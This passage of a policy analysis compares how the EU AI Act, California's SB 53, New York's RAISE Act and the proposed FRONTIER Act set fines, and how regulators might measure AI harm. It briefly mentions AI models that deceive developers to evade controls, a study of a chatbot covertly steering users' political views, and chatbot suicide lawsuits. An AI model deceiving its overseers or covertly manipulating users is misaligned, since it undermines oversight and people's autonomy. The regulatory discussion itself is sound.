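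A published method for calculating fines would show companies how the Commission intends to use this discretion. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers procedure and has no starting amounts, severity bands or multipliers. It gives a company at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and limits the response to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine.

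It does allow the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. How the potential for harm affects the fine depends on how the Commission interprets "gravity".

### What changed in July 2026

The Omnibus did not change Article 101. Its main changes to the fines in Article 99 concern medium-sized companies and the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

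Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) already had an easier rule, under which the maximum is the lower of the two figures in each tier. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME category but are still fairly small. It did so only for the middle and bottom tiers. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximums changed like this:

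| Breach | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | €35 million |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €15 million | €3 million |
| False information about an AI system | €7.5 million | €1 million |
| Any breach under Article 101 | €15 million | €15 million |

The exception for prohibited practices creates a large jump in the maximum fine. An SME with turnover of €50 million faces a maximum of €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. If it hires enough people to become a small mid-cap, the maximum rises to €35 million, even if its turnover and conduct stay the same.

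The Omnibus also gave the AI Office power over some AI systems, not just models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Office is now solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. It can fine these companies under the tiers in Article 99 and charge them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they disobey an order. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, which would add up to 1% of annual turnover after 73 days. The total grows with each day the company disobeys, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

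Oddly, these changes set a higher maximum fine for refusing a formal order from the AI Office to provide information about an AI system (3% of turnover) than for answering it falsely (1%). The company with a €20 billion turnover would face up to €600 million for refusing and up to €200 million for lying. The Office could argue that a false answer is also a failure to obey the order, but the company would reply that the Act has a specific tier for false answers. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can ignore an informal request, but any answer it gives must be correct, or the 1% tier applies.

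No one appears to have been fined under the Act so far. The Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and that companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Without a decision to examine, it is hard to predict how much severity will affect fines.

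### California and New York

California's law, by contrast, makes severity the only stated basis for the size of the penalty and sets a very low maximum. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, "dependent upon the severity of the violation". The penalty applies if they fail to publish or submit a required document, make a false statement about catastrophic risk, fail to report a serious incident, or don't follow their own safety framework. Smaller developers are also barred from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

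SB 53 doesn't define severity or list factors for judging it. A court could consider how dangerous the model was, how many people were at risk, or how badly the company behaved.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" looks more like an impact tier. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold determines which dangers a company has to assess, describe honestly and report, but crossing it doesn't raise the maximum penalty. A company that failed to report an incident would face at most $1 million whether 51 people had died or 50,000.

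The definition also excludes many ways AI can hurt large numbers of people. It covers only cases in which a model provides expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. If a chatbot's medical advice killed 100 users one at a time, the deaths would not count, because they would not come from a single incident and the model would have done none of these things.

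A company can break SB 53 without hurting anyone, for example by publishing a false statement, but the duty to report incidents depends more on actual harm. Of the four kinds of incident that a developer must report, three involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model until it leads to death or injury. An analysis from the California Legislature lists amendments to the bill that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

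The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and penalises the same four kinds of failure. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so its only tiers depend on the company's record. Within each tier, the amount again depends on severity, which this law doesn't define either. The Act set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million until lawmakers amended it in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

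The RAISE Act has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for large developers that don't file a statement naming their owners and contacts, or don't correct false information in it.

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

### A proposal in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would use the same thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order that it be suspended or restricted. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the penalty for disobeying such an order at up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

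Under this bill, a harm threshold would at least help to trigger a penalty. The danger would justify the order, and a company that ignored it would pay a penalty even if nobody had been hurt. After 60 days, a single continuing violation could cost the company $600 million. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident would also rely less on actual harm than California's law does. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four kinds of incident in the bill, only one of which requires harm, compared with three of four in California's law.

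The House has referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce and its Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

### The laws side by side

| Law | What the maximum depends on | Is actual harm necessary? | Does reach count? | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 | The rule broken | No | Yes, below the maximum | 7%, 3% or 1% of turnover (at least €35 million, €15 million or €7.5 million) |
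| AI Act, Article 101 | Nothing but turnover | No | Only as part of gravity | 3% of turnover (at least €15 million) |
| SB 53 (California) | Number of violations | No, but most reportable incidents involve harm | Only as part of severity | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Number of violations and the company's record | No, but most reportable incidents involve harm | Only as part of severity | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
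| FRONTIER Act as introduced, emergency orders only | Number of violations and days | No | In deciding whether the risk is catastrophic | $10 million per violation per day |

### Testing the laws on a false safety report

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion tests a new general-purpose model and finds that it can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The AI Office asks for the results. The company sends a report that leaves this finding out, and it publishes the same report in the United States. It has never broken these laws before, and nobody has been hurt. The maximum fines for the report are:

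| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | €600 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million |

The European maximum is more than 500 times as high as either American maximum. The company takes in about €55 million a day, or $1 million in less than half an hour. If an honest report would delay the launch by even a day, these American penalties give the company almost no financial reason to be honest. The $10 million penalty in the FRONTIER Act wouldn't apply, because it is for disobeying an emergency order.

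Multiple violations could raise the American figures. If the company repeated the false claim in three documents, a California court might count three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. In New York, the maximum would be $7 million if the second and third statements counted as "subsequent" violations. The RAISE Act doesn't specify whether a court must have found a first violation before the next one counts as subsequent. Either way, the company would need hundreds of violations to approach the European maximum.

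The European figure depends heavily on what the report is about. If the Office had asked about a chatbot that the company had built on the model, a false answer would fall under Article 99 and the maximum would be €200 million, even if the danger were the same.

Now suppose the only false statement in the report is the date of a harmless test. If the company was negligent, the maximum fine under Article 101 is still €600 million, though a fine close to that would be absurd and the Court of Justice could reduce it. In California and New York the company would probably owe nothing for the statement, because those states' laws prohibit only "materially" false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. They also exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. The two state laws therefore exclude some trivial cases that the EU leaves to the Commission's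 judgement.

If somebody later used the model to kill thousands of people, the maximum penalties for the false report would not change. Victims might be able to sue, since both state laws leave other liabilities in place. The company would also have to report the attack, and failing to do so would be another violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in California.

### When lying has a lower maximum than the breach

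Sorting breaches by rule can also give a company a reason to lie. Suppose one of the same company's apps uses a prohibited practice, and a national authority asks whether it does. An honest answer exposes the company to a fine of up to €1.4 billion. If the company lies and the authority finds out, it could face that fine plus €200 million for the lie.

*€1.4 billion ÷ €1.6 billion = 87.5%*

If the authority always imposed the maximum fine, a company that cared only about money would lie unless it thought it had more than an 87.5% chance of being caught. Article 99(7) lets the authority reward cooperation with a lower fine, which makes honesty more attractive. But a company that expected to hide the practice successfully could still gain by lying.

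Article 101 does better because it sets the same maximum fine for a false answer as for the breach it hides. If the Commission can impose both fines in full, the break-even chance falls to 50%. If it must keep the total within one maximum, lying does not raise the company's maximum fine. A more consistent rule would tie the maximum for a false answer to the breach it concealed and let the authority add the two fines together.

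### Should the maximum depend on harm?

The strongest reason for sorting breaches by which rule was broken is that the authority can use the full range of fines without proving harm. This matters because a false safety report may never hurt anyone, or its effects may be impossible to trace. The company's lawyers also can't lower the maximum fine by disputing how many people the breach affected, as BP's did by disputing how many barrels of oil it spilled. And the authority can act before a dangerous model has killed anybody, when a penalty is most useful.

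Supporters of such tiers can also point out that a company can work out its maximum fine from the rule and its turnover before it acts. This gives the company only limited certainty, because it still doesn't know what it would probably pay. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined anything up to €600 million for a breach in the 3% tier. An English workplace offence has no maximum fine, but the sentencing tables give most companies a much better idea of the likely amount.

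The main objection is that a trivial breach and a grave one can carry the same maximum fine. A large retailer falls in the 3% tier if it doesn't tell customers that they are talking to a machine when they use its chatbot. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells hospitals software for deciding which patients to treat first falls in the same tier if it neglects the software's known dangers.

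The factors in Article 99(7) largely resolve the objection in the retailer's case, since an authority can impose a small fine or none. But the tiers provide less certainty as the outcome depends more on the authority's judgement.

Discretion doesn't let the authority fine the hospital software company more than the legal maximum. If the software's failures did €2 billion of harm and the company had a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could not exceed €600 million, even if the authority was sure to catch the breach. Compensation might cover some of the remaining harm, but only for victims who could prove their case.

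Replacing these tiers with tiers based on actual harm would create a worse problem, because a false report about a biological weapon would fall into the lowest tier until somebody used the weapon. The EU could instead keep its maximum fines and publish bands below them for severity and reach. The EDPB has added such bands for the GDPR, whose maximums also depend on the rule broken. Bands would make ordinary fines more predictable, but for the gravest breaches legislators would also have to raise or abolish the maximum.

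## Measuring harm after it has happened

To base a fine on actual harm, an authority has to find out that the harm happened, show that the breach caused it and put a value on it. With AI, each of these steps can fail. Measuring harm more precisely also costs money and doesn't always make companies more careful.

### Harm that victims can't see

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that in 2020 one company's hiring software automatically rejected qualified women over 54 and men over 59, as Hilbert (2026) reports in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. An applicant would have seen only a rejection, which is common for people applying for jobs. To spot the rule, someone would have had to compare many applicants or submit the same application twice with different birth dates.

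Hilbert also describes a healthcare tool that helped decide which American patients got extra care. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs, so Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same access. A patient who missed out might not have known the tool existed.

Audits can find harm of this kind, but usually only at the level of a group. Suppose an audit shows that hiring software gives interviews to 30% of qualified men and 24% of equally qualified women. If 10,000 qualified women applied, about 600 of them lost an interview because of the bias, but nobody can tell which 600. A regulator could still use that number to set a fine, though an applicant who sued would have trouble showing that she was one of them.

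### What incident databases record

Several groups collect reports of AI harm. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from one of the larger collections, the volunteer-run AIAAIC repository. It relies mostly on news articles and other public sources, so it probably overrepresents high-profile cases. A fatal robot crash would almost certainly be included, but the 600 women would be included only if someone ran the audit and a journalist wrote about it. Hilbert calls every such report "a floor rather than a measurement", because no system tracks AI harms as a whole.

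The repository is also a poor source of data on the monetary cost of harm. Only about 64 of the incidents (6%) included any mention of compensation. Victims in other cases may have received private settlements, but a regulator can't use those to estimate what a given harm usually costs.

People who code these incidents agree well on some things. In a sample of 200, three coders reached 93% agreement on what was done afterwards, such as an apology or a recall, and 90% on who did it. Agreement on how bad the harm was, which these figures don't measure, seems to be worse. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on another collection, the AI Incident Database, whose curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information. A regulator would want to know how often this happens before using such ratings to decide a fine.

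Vei and colleagues propose ranking harms from mild to severe without estimating how much worse one is than another. This is a sensible way to decide which harms to tackle first, but it isn't enough to set a penalty. If a death ranks fifth and a serious injury fourth, the fine for the death should be higher, but the ranks don't show whether it should be 25% higher or ten times as high.

### Would it have happened anyway?

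Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide show how hard it can be to establish causation. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week in separate but coordinated cases over various alleged illegal practices, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. By 1 December the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

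These are still allegations. Hilbert notes that in a similar case against another company, Character Technologies, a judge treated the chatbot as a product. That helps plaintiffs argue that the design was defective, but they would still have to prove that the defect caused the death.

To measure harm, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a penalty, the right comparison is usually with a chatbot that followed the rules, not with a world without chatbots. A chatbot might talk some people out of suicide and make things worse for others, and a company shouldn't get credit for lives that a lawful version would also have saved.

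Suppose a company leaves out a safeguard that the law requires for users in crisis. In one year 150 of its users die by suicide, and with the safeguard 100 would have died. The breach caused 50 deaths, so if there is no better evidence about individual cases, the chance that it caused any particular death is one in three. Civil courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the death. That leads to odd results:

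| Deaths | Deaths with the safeguard | Caused by the breach | Chance for each death | Deaths the company pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 33% | 0 |
| 220 | 100 | 120 | 55% | 220 |

The company pays nothing for the 50 deaths it caused in the first row, and it pays for 100 deaths it didn't cause in the second. Real cases have better evidence, such as transcripts, but a transcript can't show what the person would have done without the conversation.

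Kaplow, in *Information and the aim of adjudication*, discusses a version of this problem in which a company's chemical makes some people ill and others get the same illness from other causes. He argues that, if the company's total payment stays the same, it can be better to compensate every victim in part than to compensate some fully and others not at all. A regulator setting a fine has an easier task, because it needs to know only how many people the chemical harmed (50), not who they are.

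It is hard to count the people a chatbot has harmed, because someone has to estimate how many would have become ill without it. People who confide in a chatbot at night may already be at higher risk. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its active users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert works out as 630,000 people. Some of them will have been ill before they used ChatGPT, and some may use it more because they are ill. The figure helps show how many vulnerable people the company reaches, but not how many the chatbot harmed.

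### An effect of one percentage point

Some effects are too small to prove for any one person but could still matter if they reach millions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's politics without telling them it is trying to.

The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried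 to change their mind.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a policy of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

A trial can detect a small effect because the groups are alike on average. News, a lost job or a conversation with a relative may change someone's view of basic income, but these should affect both groups about equally. The difference between the groups' averages is then the effect of the chatbot plus some random noise.

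An investigator usually arrives after the company has given everyone the same chatbot, so there is no group of non-users to compare with users. Suppose 10 million people used the chatbot and it raised support for a policy by 1 percentage point, or 100,000 people. If another 400,000 users came to support it for other reasons, the investigator will find 500,000 new supporters, each with a one-in-five chance of having been persuaded by the chatbot. Interviewing them won't help much, since people often don't know why they changed their minds.

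Even the trial barely detected the effect. The interval for the 1-point shift includes zero, and to exclude zero for a shift of that size with the same method, the researchers would have needed roughly 18,000 completed surveys instead of 2,566. On the finer three-question scale, the interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The researchers call that result significant based on a one-sided test, which counts only a shift in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no effect. Exposure was also low, as four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument.

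The act would be much easier to prove than the effect, which makes this a good case for an act-based penalty. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, so logs would contain thousands of examples, and the company's written instructions would show that it was deliberate. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could also catch the change by checking whether the same prompts start to get different, more political answers.

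A harm-based penalty would also have to put a monetary value on a changed opinion, even though the person may have lost nothing. If the harm is instead measured as harm to the election, a 1-point shift does little when the margin is 10 points but may decide the result when the margin is half a point, even though the number of people affected would be the same.

### The price of a death

Regulators have a standard monetary value for deaths, called the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, currently puts it at $14.2 million in 2025 prices.

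Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would prevent one death on average:

*100,000 × $142 = $14.2 million*

The figure in this example only makes sense for small risks spread over many people, because most people would pay everything they had to avoid certain death. It is not a price on any particular person.

Many AI harms have that shape. If an error in a medical chatbot raised the risk of death by 1 in 50,000 for each of 2 million users, it would cause about 40 deaths:

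*2,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 40*

*40 × $14.2 million = $568 million*

Injuries can be valued as fractions of a death. The US agency that regulates trucks and buses publishes such a scale in FMCSA's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). Applied to the current figure, it gives these amounts:

| Injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
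| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million |

The agency adds medical bills, lost work and similar costs separately. Without those costs, a self-driving bus crash with one critical injury, three serious ones and ten minor ones would come to about $13.3 million, a little less than the figure for one death.

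The figures are open to dispute. In 2024 the CPSC, the American product-safety regulator, issued guidance under which its analysts would also test a value for children twice as high as the adult one, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting in its notice in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them outside the United States, and that the value of a life would halve on a person's 18th birthday. The value used for children matters for AI because several of the chatbot lawsuits concern teenagers.

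If the basic value of $14.2 million is 30% too high, every fine that uses it is 30% too high, but a death still counts for about ten times as much as a serious injury. Errors in the fractions are worse because they change how one case compares with another.

### Losses with no market price

People may care about a coastline that they will never visit, and no market records how much. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, economists led by Richard Carson tried to find out by asking. They described the damage to about a thousand American households and a programme that would prevent another such spill, then asked whether they would vote for it if it added a certain amount to their taxes, once. Different households got different amounts, so the share who said yes at each price showed roughly what people would pay. The median was about $31 per household:

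*$31 × 91 million households = about $2.8 billion*

Contingent valuation estimates the value of a loss by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. Critics doubt that the answers measure the loss in question rather than a general wish to do something good for nature. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Defenders reply that better surveys get higher answers for larger losses. But the people surveyed didn't have to pay, which is itself a reason to treat the amounts with caution.

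The same method could put a value on lost privacy, for example by asking people what they would pay to keep their photographs out of a facial-recognition database. The answers might give a useful idea of how much people mind. But if people gave the same answer for a database of a million faces as for one of a billion, a regulator couldn't use those answers to scale a fine to the number of people affected.

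### Harm that arrives late

Suppose a company leaks a million voice recordings, and in the first year criminals use them to steal £1,000 each from 2,000 people. Over the next four years, they steal £1,000 each from another 6,000. A regulator that sets the fine after one year will count only £2 million of the £8 million stolen. If it waits five years, the company will have faced no fine in the meantime and may have closed.

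The regulator could estimate the later thefts and include them in the fine, but it would then be relying partly on potential harm again. It could also impose a first fine and add to it later, but then the company wouldn't know for years what it owed. As a compromise, it could make the company set money aside for victims who come forward later, much as American hazardous-waste operators must do for closing their sites. The problem extends beyond leaks, since Hilbert counts harms that surface only after deployment among four gaps in existing law.

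### Judging a risk after the accident

After an accident, people tend to think it was more likely than it looked beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It affects penalties because regulators and courts use their view of the risk to grade both harm and culpability.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias on 76 Stanford students. Each student watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for someone to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

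One group saw a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others saw a trial with almost the same evidence, except that the city had not hired anyone and a flood had damaged a bakery. They decided whether, given what the city knew at the time, a flood had been likely enough that it should have hired the operator. The judge warned some of them about hindsight and told them to consider how things might have turned out differently.

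| Group | Thought the operator was worth hiring |
|---|---|
| Before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with the judge's warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most of those who knew about the flood blamed the city for a decision that three-quarters of the first group would have made, and the warning made almost no difference.

The experiment was small, and the students decided alone, without the discussion a jury would have. A trial may also make people want to blame someone, whatever they think the odds were. The students who knew about the flood gave higher estimates of its probability, but some may have decided on blame first and chosen a number to match. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two effects that could both have influenced them. A bad outcome seems more predictable afterwards, and people assume that whoever caused it was careless.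 Either effect could have much the same result for a company facing a fine. Under the English guideline, rating the likelihood of a death as high instead of medium can more than double the starting amount.

Hindsight bias seems especially likely when people judge chatbot transcripts. After a suicide, a troubling message looks like an obvious warning. Hilbert calculates from OpenAI's figures that about 2 million messages a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and nearly all of them are followed by no reported death. An authority could mix the fatal conversation with a hundred similar ones that ended harmlessly and ask outside experts, who don't know which is which, where the chatbot should have stepped in. It could also look at what the company wrote about the risk before anyone died. Either would probably work better than telling the judge to be careful.

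### When precision is wasted

All this measurement is expensive, so a regulator has to decide how much of it is needed. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that measuring harm more accurately improves deterrence only to the extent that the offender, when choosing its precautions, knew or could have found out how large the harm would be.

Their paper is about damages, but Kaplow points out that the reasoning applies equally to fines. In its simplest form it goes like this:

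1. A company chooses its precautions by comparing their cost with the penalty it expects to pay.
2. At that moment it knows the average harm an accident would do, but not the harm in any particular accident.
3. An exact penalty equals the harm in each accident, so on average it equals the average harm.
4. A standard penalty set at the average harm therefore has the same expected cost.
5. So the company takes the same precautions under both.

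Suppose a company rents out delivery robots, and each robot has a 1% chance of injuring someone in a year. Half of the victims lose £20,000 and the other half, who have better-paid jobs, lose £180,000. The company can't know in advance whom a robot will hit, so it expects to pay £1,000 per robot whether the penalty matches each victim's exact loss or is set at the average of £100,000. In both cases it will spend up to £1,000 on making a robot safer. If an exact valuation costs £15,000 in expert fees, that spending doesn't improve safety.

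The first step assumes that the company can pay and cares only about the average cost. The example also assumes that the regulator catches every accident. If the regulator misses some, exact and standard penalties both need the multiplier for missed cases.

The two sides in a case will often spend too much on measuring harm if they are allowed to. A company that can cut its fine by £2 million will pay an expert £500,000 to do it, even if the result has no effect on anyone's precautions. The dispute over how many barrels BP had spilled is an extreme example. This overspending is a strong argument for standard tables of harm, like the injury scale for crashes.

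A table still has to be right on average. A regulator that took its averages from news-based incident databases would probably get them wrong, because those databases contain too many dramatic cases.

### When the company could have known

The conclusion changes if the company does know something about the harm in advance. Suppose the difference between £20,000 and £180,000 depends on where the robots work. Accidents in offices are mild, and accidents in hospitals, where robots may hit frail patients, are serious. The company knows where it sends each robot:

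| Place | Expected harm per robot | Most the company will spend with exact penalties | Most it will spend with a standard £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | £1,800 | £1,800 | £1,000 |
| Office | £200 | £200 | £1,000 |

With a single standard penalty, the company will refuse to pay £1,500 for a sensor that would prevent all £1,800 of expected harm in a hospital, and it may spend £900 in an office to prevent £200 of expected harm. Exact penalties would fix this, but so would a table with separate rows for hospitals and offices. The rows should reflect differences that a company can see beforehand, such as the place, the system's purpose and whether its users are children, but needn't reflect those that appear only afterwards, such as the victim's salary.

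For AI developers the more important case is the one in between, where the company doesn't know how much harm its product will do but could find out. Suppose a company is about to release a companion chatbot. It thinks the chatbot is equally likely to do £2 million or £18 million of harm to teenagers. A safeguard that would prevent all of the harm costs £12 million, and a test that would show which figure is right costs £1 million.

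With a standard penalty of £10 million, the company has no reason to run the test, since it would pay £10 million whatever the result. It won't buy the safeguard either, because that costs more than the penalty. With exact penalties, it can test first, buy the safeguard if the harm would be £18 million, and otherwise pay for the £2 million of harm:

*£1 million + ½ × £12 million + ½ × £2 million = £8 million*

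That is £2 million less than it would expect to pay without testing, so it runs the test. Exact penalties are valuable here because they give the company a reason to test. Kaplow adds that this works only for companies whose decision might change. If the test cost £5 million, or if the chatbot were so profitable that the company would release it unprotected anyway, exact penalties would make no difference.

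AI developers can often learn a good deal about a model by testing it before release and checking logs of what it does afterwards. OpenAI was able to estimate how many of its users show signs of psychosis, so it could presumably also find out which features those users spend the most time with. A penalty table that ignores this kind of evidence would reward developers for not collecting it. A regulator could keep the table and require the tests, or put untested products in the row with the highest penalty.

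### Victims and fairness

The accuracy result applies to deterrence, not compensation. A victim who lost £180,000 and receives £100,000 is still £80,000 short, and overpaying someone who lost £20,000 by the same amount doesn't make up for that. Kaplow accepts that accurate payments are valuable when victims are uninsured, because money is worth more to people who have lost more. This reason mostly doesn't apply if an insurer has already covered the loss.

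This suggests using tables for fines and individual assessments for compensation. Fines go to the state, so an imprecise fine doesn't leave any victim undercompensated. The division of work between English criminal and civil courts already comes close to this.

Fairness is a harder problem, because a company whose robot bruised one person may resent paying the same fine as a company whose robot crippled someone, even if both knew equally little beforehand. Whether that complaint is justified depends on whether luck should affect penalties, and the EPA and the English guideline differ on that. If results should count, a few broad categories of actual harm would be enough, and they would be easy to apply because it doesn't take an expert to tell a bruise from a lifelong disability.

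## Judging an AI system's potential for harm before any failure

A regulator that wants to act before an AI system has hurt anyone must estimate how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Product-safety authorities in the EU regularly do this for toys, tools and household goods, using a method that takes only a few multiplications.

### How the EU rates a dangerous product

When a national authority acts against a dangerous product, it may have to warn the rest of the EU through an alert system called Safety Gate. It must do so if the risk is serious, and it may do so if the risk is lower. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) contains the current method for rating the risk:

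1. The authority describes how the product could hurt someone, in three to five steps that take the shortest path from the defect to the injury.
2. It grades the injury from 1 to 4. Level 1 needs only first aid. Level 2 may need a hospital visit, with recovery within six months. Level 3 normally means a hospital stay and lasting effects. Level 4 could be fatal or cause more than about 10% disability.
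3. It estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities together.
4. It looks up the severity and the probability in a grid.

If a product could hurt people in several ways, the authority rates each one and uses the highest rating.

An earlier version of the method, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), includes the example of a hammer with a weak head. A piece of the head could fly off and blind the user in one eye:

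| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The head breaks at some point in the hammer's life | 1/10 |
| A piece hits the user's upper body | 1/10 |
| It hits the head | 1/3 |
| It hits an eye | 1/20 |

*1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000*

The 2019 guidelines put blindness in one eye at level 3. In the grid now in force, that makes the hammer a high risk:

| Probability over the product's life | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
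|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Lower | Low | Low | Low | Low |

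The rating depends on some rough judgements. An official who thought that losing an eye caused more than 10% disability would have to choose level 4, which would make the risk serious. The first probability came from a strength test, but the others are guesses based on how much of the body each part takes up.

The 2019 guidelines recommend changing the doubtful numbers to see whether the rating changes. In one example, seeds in a decorative candle could catch fire and fill a home with toxic fumes. The estimated chance of a death is 0.675%, which counts as a serious risk. If the chance that someone inhales the fumes is 0.1% instead of 5%, or fifty times lower, the total falls to 0.0135%, but the rating is still "serious".

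A regulator that accepts potential harm as a basis for penalties could use these ratings to choose a penalty band, much as an English court uses harm categories, though the method itself doesn't set a fine.

### The same calculation for an insulin tool

The AI tool that recommends insulin doses is a good test of the method. Medical devices have their own safety rules, but the arithmetic would be the same. Too much insulin can kill, so the severity is 4. An assessor might make these guesses about one patient, over the whole time that the patient uses the tool:

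| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The tool recommends a dangerously high dose at least once | 1/50 |
| The patient takes it without noticing the mistake | 1/4 |
| Nobody is there to help when the patient's blood sugar drops | 1/10 |
| The patient dies | 1/10 |

*1/50 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/20,000*

That is a high risk. Hospital records of other insulin overdoses could improve the last two guesses, and a trial with patients could improve the second. The first depends on the software, and it can change the result completely:

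| Chance that the tool recommends a dangerous dose | Chance of a death | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,000 | Serious |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 20,000 | High |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 200,000 | Medium |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | Low |

The assessor therefore needs to know the tool's error rate to within about a factor of ten. A laboratory can estimate that rate for a hammer by breaking a few dozen of them, but this kind of test relies on three things that may be missing for a new AI system.

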